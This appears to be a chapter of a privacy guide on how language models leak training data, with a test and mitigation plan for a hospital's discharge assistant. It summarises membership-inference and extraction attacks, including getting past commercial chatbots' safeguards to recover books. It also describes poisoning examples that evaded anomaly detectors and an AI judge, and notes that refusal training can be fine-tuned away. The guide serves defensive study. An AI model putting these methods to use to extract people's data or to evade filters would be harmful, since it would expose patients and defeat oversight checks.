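The simplest membership test, which looks for a low loss, makes many mistakes on language models. A routine note is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains on similar data. One of the strongest, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), has three steps:

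1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the same pool of records, so that any given record is in the training data of about half of them.
2. For the record in question, collect the losses of the models that trained on it and of those that did not.
3. Work out which of the two groups the target model's loss fits better. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the score.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA on a much larger scale than earlier work. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 web collection, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. AUC here is the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member.

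| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass through the data | 0.699 |
| 1 billion | One pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes through half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 |

AUC stayed below 0.7 when a model made a single pass through the amount of text recommended for its size. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable under those conditions, but they were when every size trained on the same amount of data. Longer records and those used late in training tended to be easier to identify.

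The results for individual records were unstable. Changing the order of the training data could turn a correct answer about a record into a wrong one, so the group should not tell a patient that a note is safe based on one training run.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what attacks using less compute could achieve in the same setting. Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for low-compute attacks on pretrained models, but many used documents written after the model's training as their examples of text it hadn't been trained on. An attack could score well on such a test by telling new documents from old ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) makes the same criticism and points to tests in which documents are randomly included in or excluded from training.

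Fine-tuned models are more exposed than pretrained ones, probably because developers make several passes through a small dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six synthetic text datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. Attacks without a reference model scored only about 0.6. The hospital's purchased notes will be fine-tuning data, so these figures are a better guide to their risk than the pretraining results.

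### How an average can hide exposed patients

Suppose a model has memorised the records of 100 patients out of 10,000 so thoroughly that an attack always identifies them, while for the other 9,900 the attack is no better than guessing. The AUC is:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

That score makes the model look safe, since guessing scores 0.5. A better measure is the true positive rate, the share of members the attack correctly identifies, at a threshold where it wrongly labels very few non-members as members. If the tester allows a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, guessing would identify 0.1 per cent of members, while this attack would identify about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as many.

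In real tests, one measure can also rise without the other. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for a second pass, the AUC rose considerably, but the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not.

On one dataset, the window-based attack identified 19.8 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, more than twice the best earlier result. How much an attacker can conclude from a positive result depends on how many of the people under suspicion were in the training set. If half of them were, about 95 per cent of the accusations would be correct. If only one in 100 was, the figure falls to:

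(0.01 × 0.198) ÷ (0.01 × 0.198 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 17 per cent

An attacker who already suspects that a colleague took part in a study learns much more from the attack than one who runs it on a whole town. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack identified 2.6 per cent of the members of another dataset. If it identified the same share of a training set of 200,000 notes, it would identify 5,200 of them.

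### Extracting books

To measure extraction, researchers usually give the model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A single attempt gives a yes or no, but a tester who can see the model's probabilities can multiply those of the 50 tokens to get the chance of producing the whole passage. If the model assigned each token a probability of 90 per cent, that chance would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

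*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Most models had memorised little of most books. However, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, though only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the collection that contained the books.

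The results varied greatly between books. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time covered 43 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but 0.12 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The researchers also recovered a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel starting from its first few words.

They ran the same test on books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold, which is good evidence that the other results were due to memorisation.

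Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the largest share of the first *Harry Potter* novel recovered from each chatbot.

| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to get past safeguards first? |
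|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the best results from single runs with different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the four companies. Most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The researchers also chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. The companies have since replaced all four models, and the percentages may not apply to the new ones.

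The book results show that a model can memorise particular documents completely even if it memorises little on average, and that safeguards on a chatbot's answers do not remove what the model has memorised. They do not show that the assistant would reproduce a patient's note, because a bestseller appears on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas a clinical note may appear only once in a training set.

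### Telling memorised text from predictable text

A language model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. Anyone who has read a few discharge letters could guess the end of "The patient was discharged home in a stable".

In follow-up work, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this misleads testers. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages exactly. The false positive rate, based on the later articles, was 1.84 per cent, so about 24 per cent of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the model completed 0.74 per cent of the training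 passages exactly, and the false positive rate was at most 0.04 per cent.

The test on longer phrases found fewer matches, but they were much stronger evidence of memorisation. A hospital that tested its model only on short phrases would find an alarming number of matches and be unable to tell whether they showed memorisation.

The remedy is to score held-out records, which the model never saw, in exactly the same way. For each training record, the tester computes:

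*p* = (1 + number of held-out records that score at least as high) ÷ (number of held-out records + 1)

A small *p* means that few unseen records are as easy for the model to produce as the training record being tested. If none of 999 held-out notes scores as high as a particular training note, *p* is 1 in 1,000. A tester who wants a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent therefore needs at least 999 held-out notes. The comparison is fair only if the held-out notes resemble the training notes in source, format and length.

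This method also distinguishes text the model has memorised from text an attacker could realistically obtain. A test that used a later book by the same author as a baseline found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weakest memorised passages would have needed around 10²¹ attempts. Such passages matter more for deciding whether the model contains the book than for predicting what users will see.

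Membership and extraction results can also differ, so a test for one cannot replace a test for the other. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of those.

### Recovering images from shared updates

In federated learning, an attacker who controls the central server, or intercepts a clinic's update, starts with a guess at the data and computes the gradient that the guess would produce. A program then adjusts the guess to reduce this distance:

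‖gradient from the guess − gradient from the clinic‖²

When the two gradients match, the guess may resemble the clinic's data. But a different set of images can sometimes produce almost the same gradient, especially if the clinic averaged its gradient over many images.

Researchers first demonstrated the attack on single samples. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), later versions work on large batches, combine information from several rounds of training, and recover text as well as pictures. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) warn that such attacks could reconstruct patients' scans. They tested a defence on several types of medical image.

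Other researchers doubt that the attack works in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested the usual optimisation method on image classifiers and object detectors in realistic settings. It concludes that reconstruction is improbable with modern, well-tuned models, even when an update comes from a single image. All three object detectors resisted the attack in normal training. One became vulnerable when participants trained it in a mode normally used only for running a finished model.

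That result is reassuring if the server follows the rules and only analyses what it receives. The study did not cover text, or a dishonest server that alters the weights it sends. The group should test the exact training settings its clinics will use, because one setting changed the result for that detector.

### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Poisoning can make inversion easier. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attacker who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset and later queries the finished model. The poisoned examples make the model more likely to repeat questions that other people contributed. The attacker has no direct access to those people's data, the model's parameters or its probabilities.

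Researchers tested four models, using public mathematics and coding datasets in place of proprietary ones. They added 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones and measured the share of other people's questions that the models reproduced almost word for word. The share rose from 2.38 to 8.84 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 1.90 to 5.85 per cent for one with 8 billion.

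The attack was usually weaker when the attacker could only chat with a company's model and hope that the company would train on the conversations. In one case, such conversations raised the rate to 3.49 per cent, compared with 8.44 per cent when the attacker submitted the same number of finished examples. Training the model to predict only answers, not questions, also reduced the leakage of questions, but poisoning still increased that leakage in most cases.

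These are the poisoned examples that mostly escaped the filters described earlier. Five of the nine anomaly-detector configurations caught none of them. The best configuration overall caught 39 per cent, but nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The language-model judge caught 4 per cent.

For the hospital, this means a contractor who never sees the purchased notes might still be able to make them easier to extract. Nobody has shown this with clinical notes, which differ from mathematics questions. The contractors' examples have an inversion score of only 3 because the patients in them are invented, but the score doesn't account for the effect the examples could have on other data in the same model. The group can check for this effect by fine-tuning one version of the model on the notes alone and another on the notes plus the contractors' examples, then comparing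 how much of the notes they can extract from each.

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a unique, random string that a developer plants in the training data to see whether the model memorises it. Its randomness means the model cannot work it out from general knowledge of language. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this test and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails.

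The hospital could invent a patient and add a note that ends with a six-digit reference number. After training, staff ask how likely the model considers each of the million possible numbers in that position, and rank them. The canary's exposure is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| 500,000 | 1 bit |

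Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. At rank 1, the model assigns the planted number a higher probability than any other. At rank 1,000, it probably would not write the number when asked, but an attacker who could check guesses would need at most 1,000 tries instead of up to a million. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposure can therefore detect slight memorisation that a test of the model's written answers would miss.

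Some canaries will score well by luck. A number the model has never seen has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 bits, so among 100 such numbers there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one does. Staff should therefore also rank some numbers they did not plant and compare their scores with those of the canaries. They should compare canaries only with others that have the same number of candidates, since a four-digit code cannot exceed 13.3 bits.

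Canaries are an imperfect measure of real risk because a model may memorise a random number in an invented note more or less easily than a diagnosis in a real one. Tests on genuine records are also needed.

### A test plan for the hospital's assistant

The group has to prepare most of the test before training, because it cannot create a fair set of held-out records afterwards.

1. *Hold out patients at random.* Set aside about 10,000 of the 200,000 purchased notes. Choose whole patients, because two notes about one person often share phrases, and a note in the training set would make the held-out one look familiar.
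2. *Plant canaries.* Add 100 that appear once, 100 that appear four times and 100 that appear 16 times. Put half of each group in before cleaning and half after it. Masking may delete the first half, which would be a success for masking but would reveal nothing about memorisation. List them all in the lineage record, so that nobody mistakes them for poison.
3. *Train reference models.* The ideal reference is the same model trained without the record in question. A real attacker cannot obtain that, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* notes, but the group can come close because it has the data and the training code.
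4. *Run the membership test.* Score 10,000 included notes and the 10,000 held-out ones. Set the threshold so that the test wrongly identifies ten held-out notes, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and report the true positive rate.
5. *Run the extraction test.* Use 50-token continuations and compare the two sets of notes. Report what an attacker could obtain within a stated number of attempts.
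6. *Look at the most exposed people.* Report results separately for rare diseases, long notes and patients with many notes. Have a clinician read the highest-scoring notes to judge what harm their release would do.
7. *Repeat the tests* after any further training, and before the clinics receive a new version.

Suppose the membership test identifies 150 of the 10,000 included notes. The true positive rate is then 1.5 per cent, 15 times what guessing would achieve. If the same rate held for all 190,000 notes in the training set, the attack would identify 2,850 of them, compared with about 190 by guessing.

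The group should decide before the test what result would stop the release. Otherwise the team that built the assistant will be tempted to accept any result. The group should also measure the assistant's usefulness with and without canaries, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* did, to check that the canaries have not made it worse.

### When an attack fails

A failed extraction attack shows only that one method did not work with the effort applied. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but that failure does not necessarily mean the model has memorised nothing. The text may still be in the parameters, and a different prompt or a longer search might extract it.

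Attack methods also improve. The window-based attack more than doubled the best earlier true positive rate on one dataset without any change to the models under attack. The clinics will keep their copies of the parameters, so someone could attack the current model with methods developed later.

A small sample can miss leaks, just as it can miss planted notes in the broker's delivery. If staff try to extract 3,000 randomly chosen notes and recover none, the attack might still succeed on about 190 of the 190,000 notes in the training set, or 0.1 per cent.

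A failed attack is more informative if the testers show that the attack can succeed. The group could run it on a copy of the assistant deliberately trained on some notes 50 times. If the attack cannot recover even those notes, its failure on the real model is very little evidence that the model's training data cannot be recovered.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If the assistant's parameters contain personal data, the group would be sharing patients' data with the clinics by sending them the model, even if it sends no notes.

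The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. It rejects the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it consists of numbers. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and someone may be able to get it out. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of both of the following is insignificant:

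- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident

The assessment has to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to recover training data. Twelve clinics will have the hospital model's parameters, so these means include attacks that need them. A model trained on the same data might pass if only the group's own staff could query it. Some models fail because of what they are designed to do, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

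*EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the developer needs evidence that model inversion and other attacks cannot recover personal data. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* recommends a set procedure for assessing and documenting the risk. The hospital's test results would belong in that documentation, along with the attacks it tried, the access it assumed an attacker would have and the number of records it tested.

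Regulators judge each model individually, and the Board sets no numerical limit for "insignificant". Slides from its secretariat, EDPB (2025), refer to older guidance on anonymisation, whose criteria are whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person or infer something about them. By those criteria, an average X-ray of pneumonia would probably raise no concern, but a recognisable face would, even if it matched no single photograph.

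A true positive rate 15 times higher than guessing would make it hard to call the risk insignificant, especially for health records. With that result, the group should treat the model as personal data and put the clinics under the same legal duties as if it had sent them the notes.

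## Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

An organisation can limit data inversion at three points. Before training, it can leave data out. During training, it can use a method that restricts how much the model learns from any one record. After training, it can restrict what people can get from the model. Earlier measures are more reliable because they depend less on predicting how someone will attack.

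The table matches each measure to the inversion tiers from the hospital group's ratings. None of the official documents prescribes how to do this, so the matching is a judgement.

| When | Measure | Inversion tiers that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Leave out fields and sources the model does not need | All |
| Before training | Look records up at the time of use instead of training on them | Medium and high |
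| During training | Train with differential privacy | High; medium if the model stays useful enough |
| After training | Require accounts, limit queries, hide confidence scores, filter outputs | Medium and high |
| After training | Keep the parameters in-house | High |

### Leaving data out

Excluding a note from the training set prevents anyone from extracting it from the model. Masking names and numbers is a partial version of this measure, because the rest of the note stays in the training set.

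Retrieval-augmented generation lets a system use records without training a model on them. Software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. Staff can delete a record from the store or restrict who can search it, and neither is possible once a model has been trained on the record. OWASP advises protecting the store as carefully as training data, because its contents also control the model's behaviour. The software must check each user's permissions before it searches, or the model may show someone a record they have no right to see.

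The patient's record, which is included in the prompt, gives the discharge assistant most of what it needs. It needs other patients' notes only to learn what a good summary looks like, and the contractors' 3,000 invented examples may be enough for that. The group should fine-tune one version without the purchased notes and ask clinicians to compare it with a version that used them. If the clinicians see no real difference, the group can leave out the purchased notes, the only source with a high inversion score.

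### What differential privacy guarantees

If the notes do improve the assistant, differential privacy can limit how much each note changes the model.

Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M(D) is the model that training on D produces. It varies from run to run because training involves random choices. S is any set of possible models. Training is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if this holds for every such pair of datasets and every S:

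P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could affect the model, so it could learn nothing from its data.

δ allows for a small chance that the protection fails, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each of 200,000 notes with a probability of 0.00001 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001, but it would release two notes on average. The group should therefore choose a δ far below 1 in 200,000.

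The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let S be all the models for which an attacker's test would conclude that a certain note was in the training set. If the note was there, the probability of landing in S is the test's true positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate. So:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2 and with a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.74 per cent of members, because e^ε is about 7.39. In the example test of the hospital's assistant, the attack identified 1.5 per cent. If the group had trained with ε = 2 and each patient had only one note, that result would indicate a mistake in the training software.

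*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that computation on the finished model cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The limit on what the model can reveal therefore still applies when clinics hold the parameters, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Private training, step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version, which works like this:

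1. Pick a random batch of about B examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, with one number per parameter.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together and divide by B.
5. Add random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every number in the average.
6. Use the noisy average to update the model, then repeat with a new batch.
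7. Calculate the total privacy loss from the noise, the batch size, the size of the dataset and the number of updates. Software called a privacy accountant does this, and can also work backwards from a target ε to the noise required.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the clipping limit C is 1. A note about a very rare disease produces the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A routine note produces (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. In a batch of 1,000, neither note can move the average by more than 0.001, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether either note was in the batch.

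Larger batches help because the same amount of noise is spread over more examples. Doubling the batch size halves the noise in the average, but it also uses each record more often, which the privacy accounting has to include.

The calculated ε is correct only if the software follows the method exactly. For example, most accounting assumes that each batch is selected at random, so a program that goes through the data in a fixed order would not give the same protection. The group should use an established library instead of writing its own code. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes an open-source library with tools for clipping, noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing.

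### Protecting a sequence or protecting a person

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in 2025, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it.

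A guarantee that covers single records suits web text, where the repeated facts are mostly public. It suits patient notes less well, because one person's diagnosis may appear in every note from a long illness. If a patient has k notes and the guarantee covers single notes, the patient's protection weakens from ε to kε. At ε = 2, having three notes raises the ceiling on the membership test from 0.74 per cent to about 40 per cent, and with ten notes there is no useful ceiling.

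*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that the exact limit is slightly tighter than kε. For two copies at ε = 1, the largest possible gap between a test's true and false positive rates is 63 percentage points, compared with 76 using kε. The improvement is too small to help a patient with ten notes.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's records together where records clearly belong to particular people. For the hospital, this means computing one gradient from all of a patient's notes and clipping it. The training set then contains fewer protected units, so the same ε requires more noise relative to what the model can learn. Limiting each patient to a few notes reduces the extra noise. Both approaches need a reliable patient identifier, which the broker may have removed, and neither protects a mother's diagnosis that appears in her daughter's notes.

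Preparing training data can also create hidden copies of documents. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states that some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit. Removing duplicates before training therefore strengthens protection for the people the text describes.

### The cost of private pretraining

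VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, and its developers trained it with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They used the same 13-trillion-token data mixture that was used for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, or roughly 530 million tokens.

A Gemma model trained with differential privacy showed no memorisation in the usual extraction test, which used 50-token continuations of about a million training samples. There were no exact matches, and no approximate matches that differed by up to 10 per cent. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation in the same test.

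This made the model less capable. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
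| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Privacy does not explain all of the gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training method. But the largest loss is in general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rarely repeated facts.

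Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this loss more closely in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and measured what share of the claims the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent. Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters, scored 50.3 per cent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although its training ended before the articles existed. VaultGemma wrote false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn, rather than just leaving them out.

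McKenna and colleagues trained models of up to 778 million parameters with differential privacy, varied the amount of noise, and used the results to predict the best way to use a computing budget. For the same budget, the best model is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Beyond a certain point, more computing power hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from about a billion people, even at ε ≈ 10. A hospital group therefore cannot pretrain a model this way, but it might be able to fine-tune one.

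### The cost of private fine-tuning

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They gave the model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. The private version used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. The last two columns show accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers.

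| Model | Recovered, ordinary training | Recovered, ε = 5 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Private training prevented all 9,600 attempted extractions, and ten random attempts at each item also recovered nothing. It lowered accuracy by 13 to 31 percentage points, and VaultGemma ended up no better than guessing. A careful developer might lose less accuracy. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate for every kind of training and batches of 64 examples, whereas private training usually works best with much larger batches.

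In the same experiment, gradient clipping without noise delayed leakage in some models but did not prevent it. In Gemma 3, clipping raised the share of items recovered after 50 repetitions from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent. A supplier who advertises gradient clipping alone as a privacy measure is leaving out the noise that the method also requires.

VaultGemma's results show that private pretraining does not protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8 per cent of the items that had appeared 50 times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also point out that private fine-tuning does not protect personal data that the base model has already memorised. The hospital therefore has to ask which data a supplier's ε covers.

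Ramesh and colleagues found a smaller but still relevant loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about those topics.

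A separate test used invented facts and the much smaller GPT-2. When trained without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. When trained with noise at ε = 13 or below, it did not learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total. These thresholds probably do not apply to larger models and datasets, but the results suggest that private fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts.

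The discharge assistant depends less on such facts, because its prompt contains the patient's medicines and allergies. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. The hospital could therefore use private fine-tuning to teach the assistant the style of a summary, but should keep dose information in a prescribing guide that the software consults. The hospital should still measure false statements directly, because the privately trained model in the GPT-J experiments was often better at predicting text but worse at getting facts right.

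A fair comparison also needs equal amounts of training. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for security incident teams, attributes most of the reduction in memorisation to training with one-eighth as many updates. Private training added a formal privacy guarantee and reduced memorisation slightly further. A developer who does not need the guarantee could get much of the benefit by training for less time.

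### Is a large ε worth having?

Many developers choose a large ε to keep their models useful. The mathematical guarantee then becomes very weak, but known attacks often fail anyway.

Noor and colleagues could not tell the results at ε = 3, 5 and 8 apart. They extracted nothing at any setting, and membership inference was close to guessing. Some of the items appeared 50 times, so at ε = 5 the formal limit for them was e²⁵⁰, which is too large to guarantee any useful protection. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but they cite experiments in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing records.

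Part of the explanation is that some secrets are hard to guess. Che and colleagues show that an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most:

e^ε × chance of guessing it without the model + δ

For large ε, a second limit of 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − chance of guessing the secret) also applies, again assuming a negligible δ. The table uses the lower limit and assumes that the secret appears in only one record.

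| What the attacker wants | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random six-digit number, in one guess | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 0.3% |
| Membership, with 0.1% false positives | 0.74% | 15% | Almost 100% |
| One of 20 equally likely diagnoses | 37% | 99% | Almost 100% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee still protects a random reference number well, but it sets no useful limit on guessing a diagnosis. The guarantee covers the worst case, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But diagnoses and membership are what a hospital most needs to protect, so it has more reason than most organisations to want a small ε.

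Other studies give reasons not to rely on failed attacks as evidence of privacy. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested membership inference on privately trained models and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that better-designed canaries exposed memorisation in Gemma 3 1B after private training with very little noise. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that combined poisoning with extraction and recovered a Social Security number from a small model despite private training.

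A large ε is therefore better than no differential privacy, but the organisation should treat it like any other defence without a guarantee and test it with strong attacks. It should not cite ε = 8 to a regulator as proof that a model is anonymous. If the hospital cannot train a useful assistant with a small ε for each patient, it should consider leaving the notes out of the training data before raising ε until the model works.

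### Restricting outputs and access

Restrictions on the finished model cost far less than private training, but they do not change what it has memorised. They therefore work only while the organisation controls access to the model.

*Hiding confidence scores* makes membership inference harder but does little against extraction. Noor and colleagues' simulated attacker saw only Llama's written answers and still recovered 94.7 per cent of the items that appeared 20 times in the model's ordinary fine-tuning data.

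*Output filters* compare an answer with the training data and block long exact matches. They are worth having because they prevent accidental copying. But an answer with a few words changed can pass and still reveal a patient's name and diagnosis. Che and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such filters hide memorisation without removing it. A filter can also leak information, because a blocked answer may confirm that the text was in the training set. If the clinics ran the filter themselves, they would need some form of index to the notes.

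*Query limits* work against attacks that need many attempts. If the model produces a passage in 0.1 per cent of attempts, a limit of 100 queries keeps the chance of extracting it below 10 per cent. Someone with ten accounts could make 1,000 queries and raise that chance to 63 per cent, so the group has to limit queries per person, not just per account. Query limits don't protect strongly memorised text, because one query was usually enough to extract items that appeared often in the training data in tests by Noor and colleagues.

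*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline requests for private or copyrighted text. It had mixed results in the book-extraction experiments on chatbots. Che and colleagues also cite the extraction of training data from safety-trained commercial models. Refusals help against casual requests, but a clinic that has the model's parameters could fine-tune it to stop refusing.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports better results from smoothing a fine-tuned model's predictions. In five of six settings, planted strings were about as hard to recover as random ones. The paper also reports that LoRA alone did not prevent memorisation.

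The hospital's plan to give twelve clinics the parameters would make most of these restrictions useless, since each clinic could remove the filter, ignore the query limit and read the probabilities directly. Running the assistant on the group's own servers would keep the restrictions in place and let staff watch for suspicious queries. The clinics would then depend on the group's connection and have to send it their patients' records, which creates a different privacy risk. Accepting these drawbacks is reasonable if the model is trained on the purchased notes without strong differential privacy. If the group leaves the notes out of training, it has much less reason to withhold the parameters.

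### When secure aggregation hides poisoning

If the clinics train the assistant through federated learning, secure aggregation can help protect them from gradient inversion by revealing only the total of their updates to the central server.

In a simple version, each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number. One clinic adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total. Suppose clinics A and B share the number 5, A and C share −2, B and C share 7, and C is malicious.

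| Clinic | True update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +5, −2 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −5, +7 | 3.2 |
| C | 9.0 | +2, −7 | 4.0 |
| Total | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 |

The server gets the correct total without learning any clinic's update. But honest clinic A and dishonest clinic C send it the same number. The server can no longer use a median or trimmed mean to limit C's influence, because both require the true updates. Real systems use much larger random numbers but have the same problem.

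The group could divide the twelve clinics into four sets of three, use secure aggregation within each set and compare the four totals. A strange total would narrow the search to three clinics, but each clinic's update would be hidden among only three instead of twelve. The group could instead check individual updates inside confidential computing hardware, which OWASP recommends for hiding data from engineers even while a program is using it. Everyone would then have to trust the hardware and the checking software.

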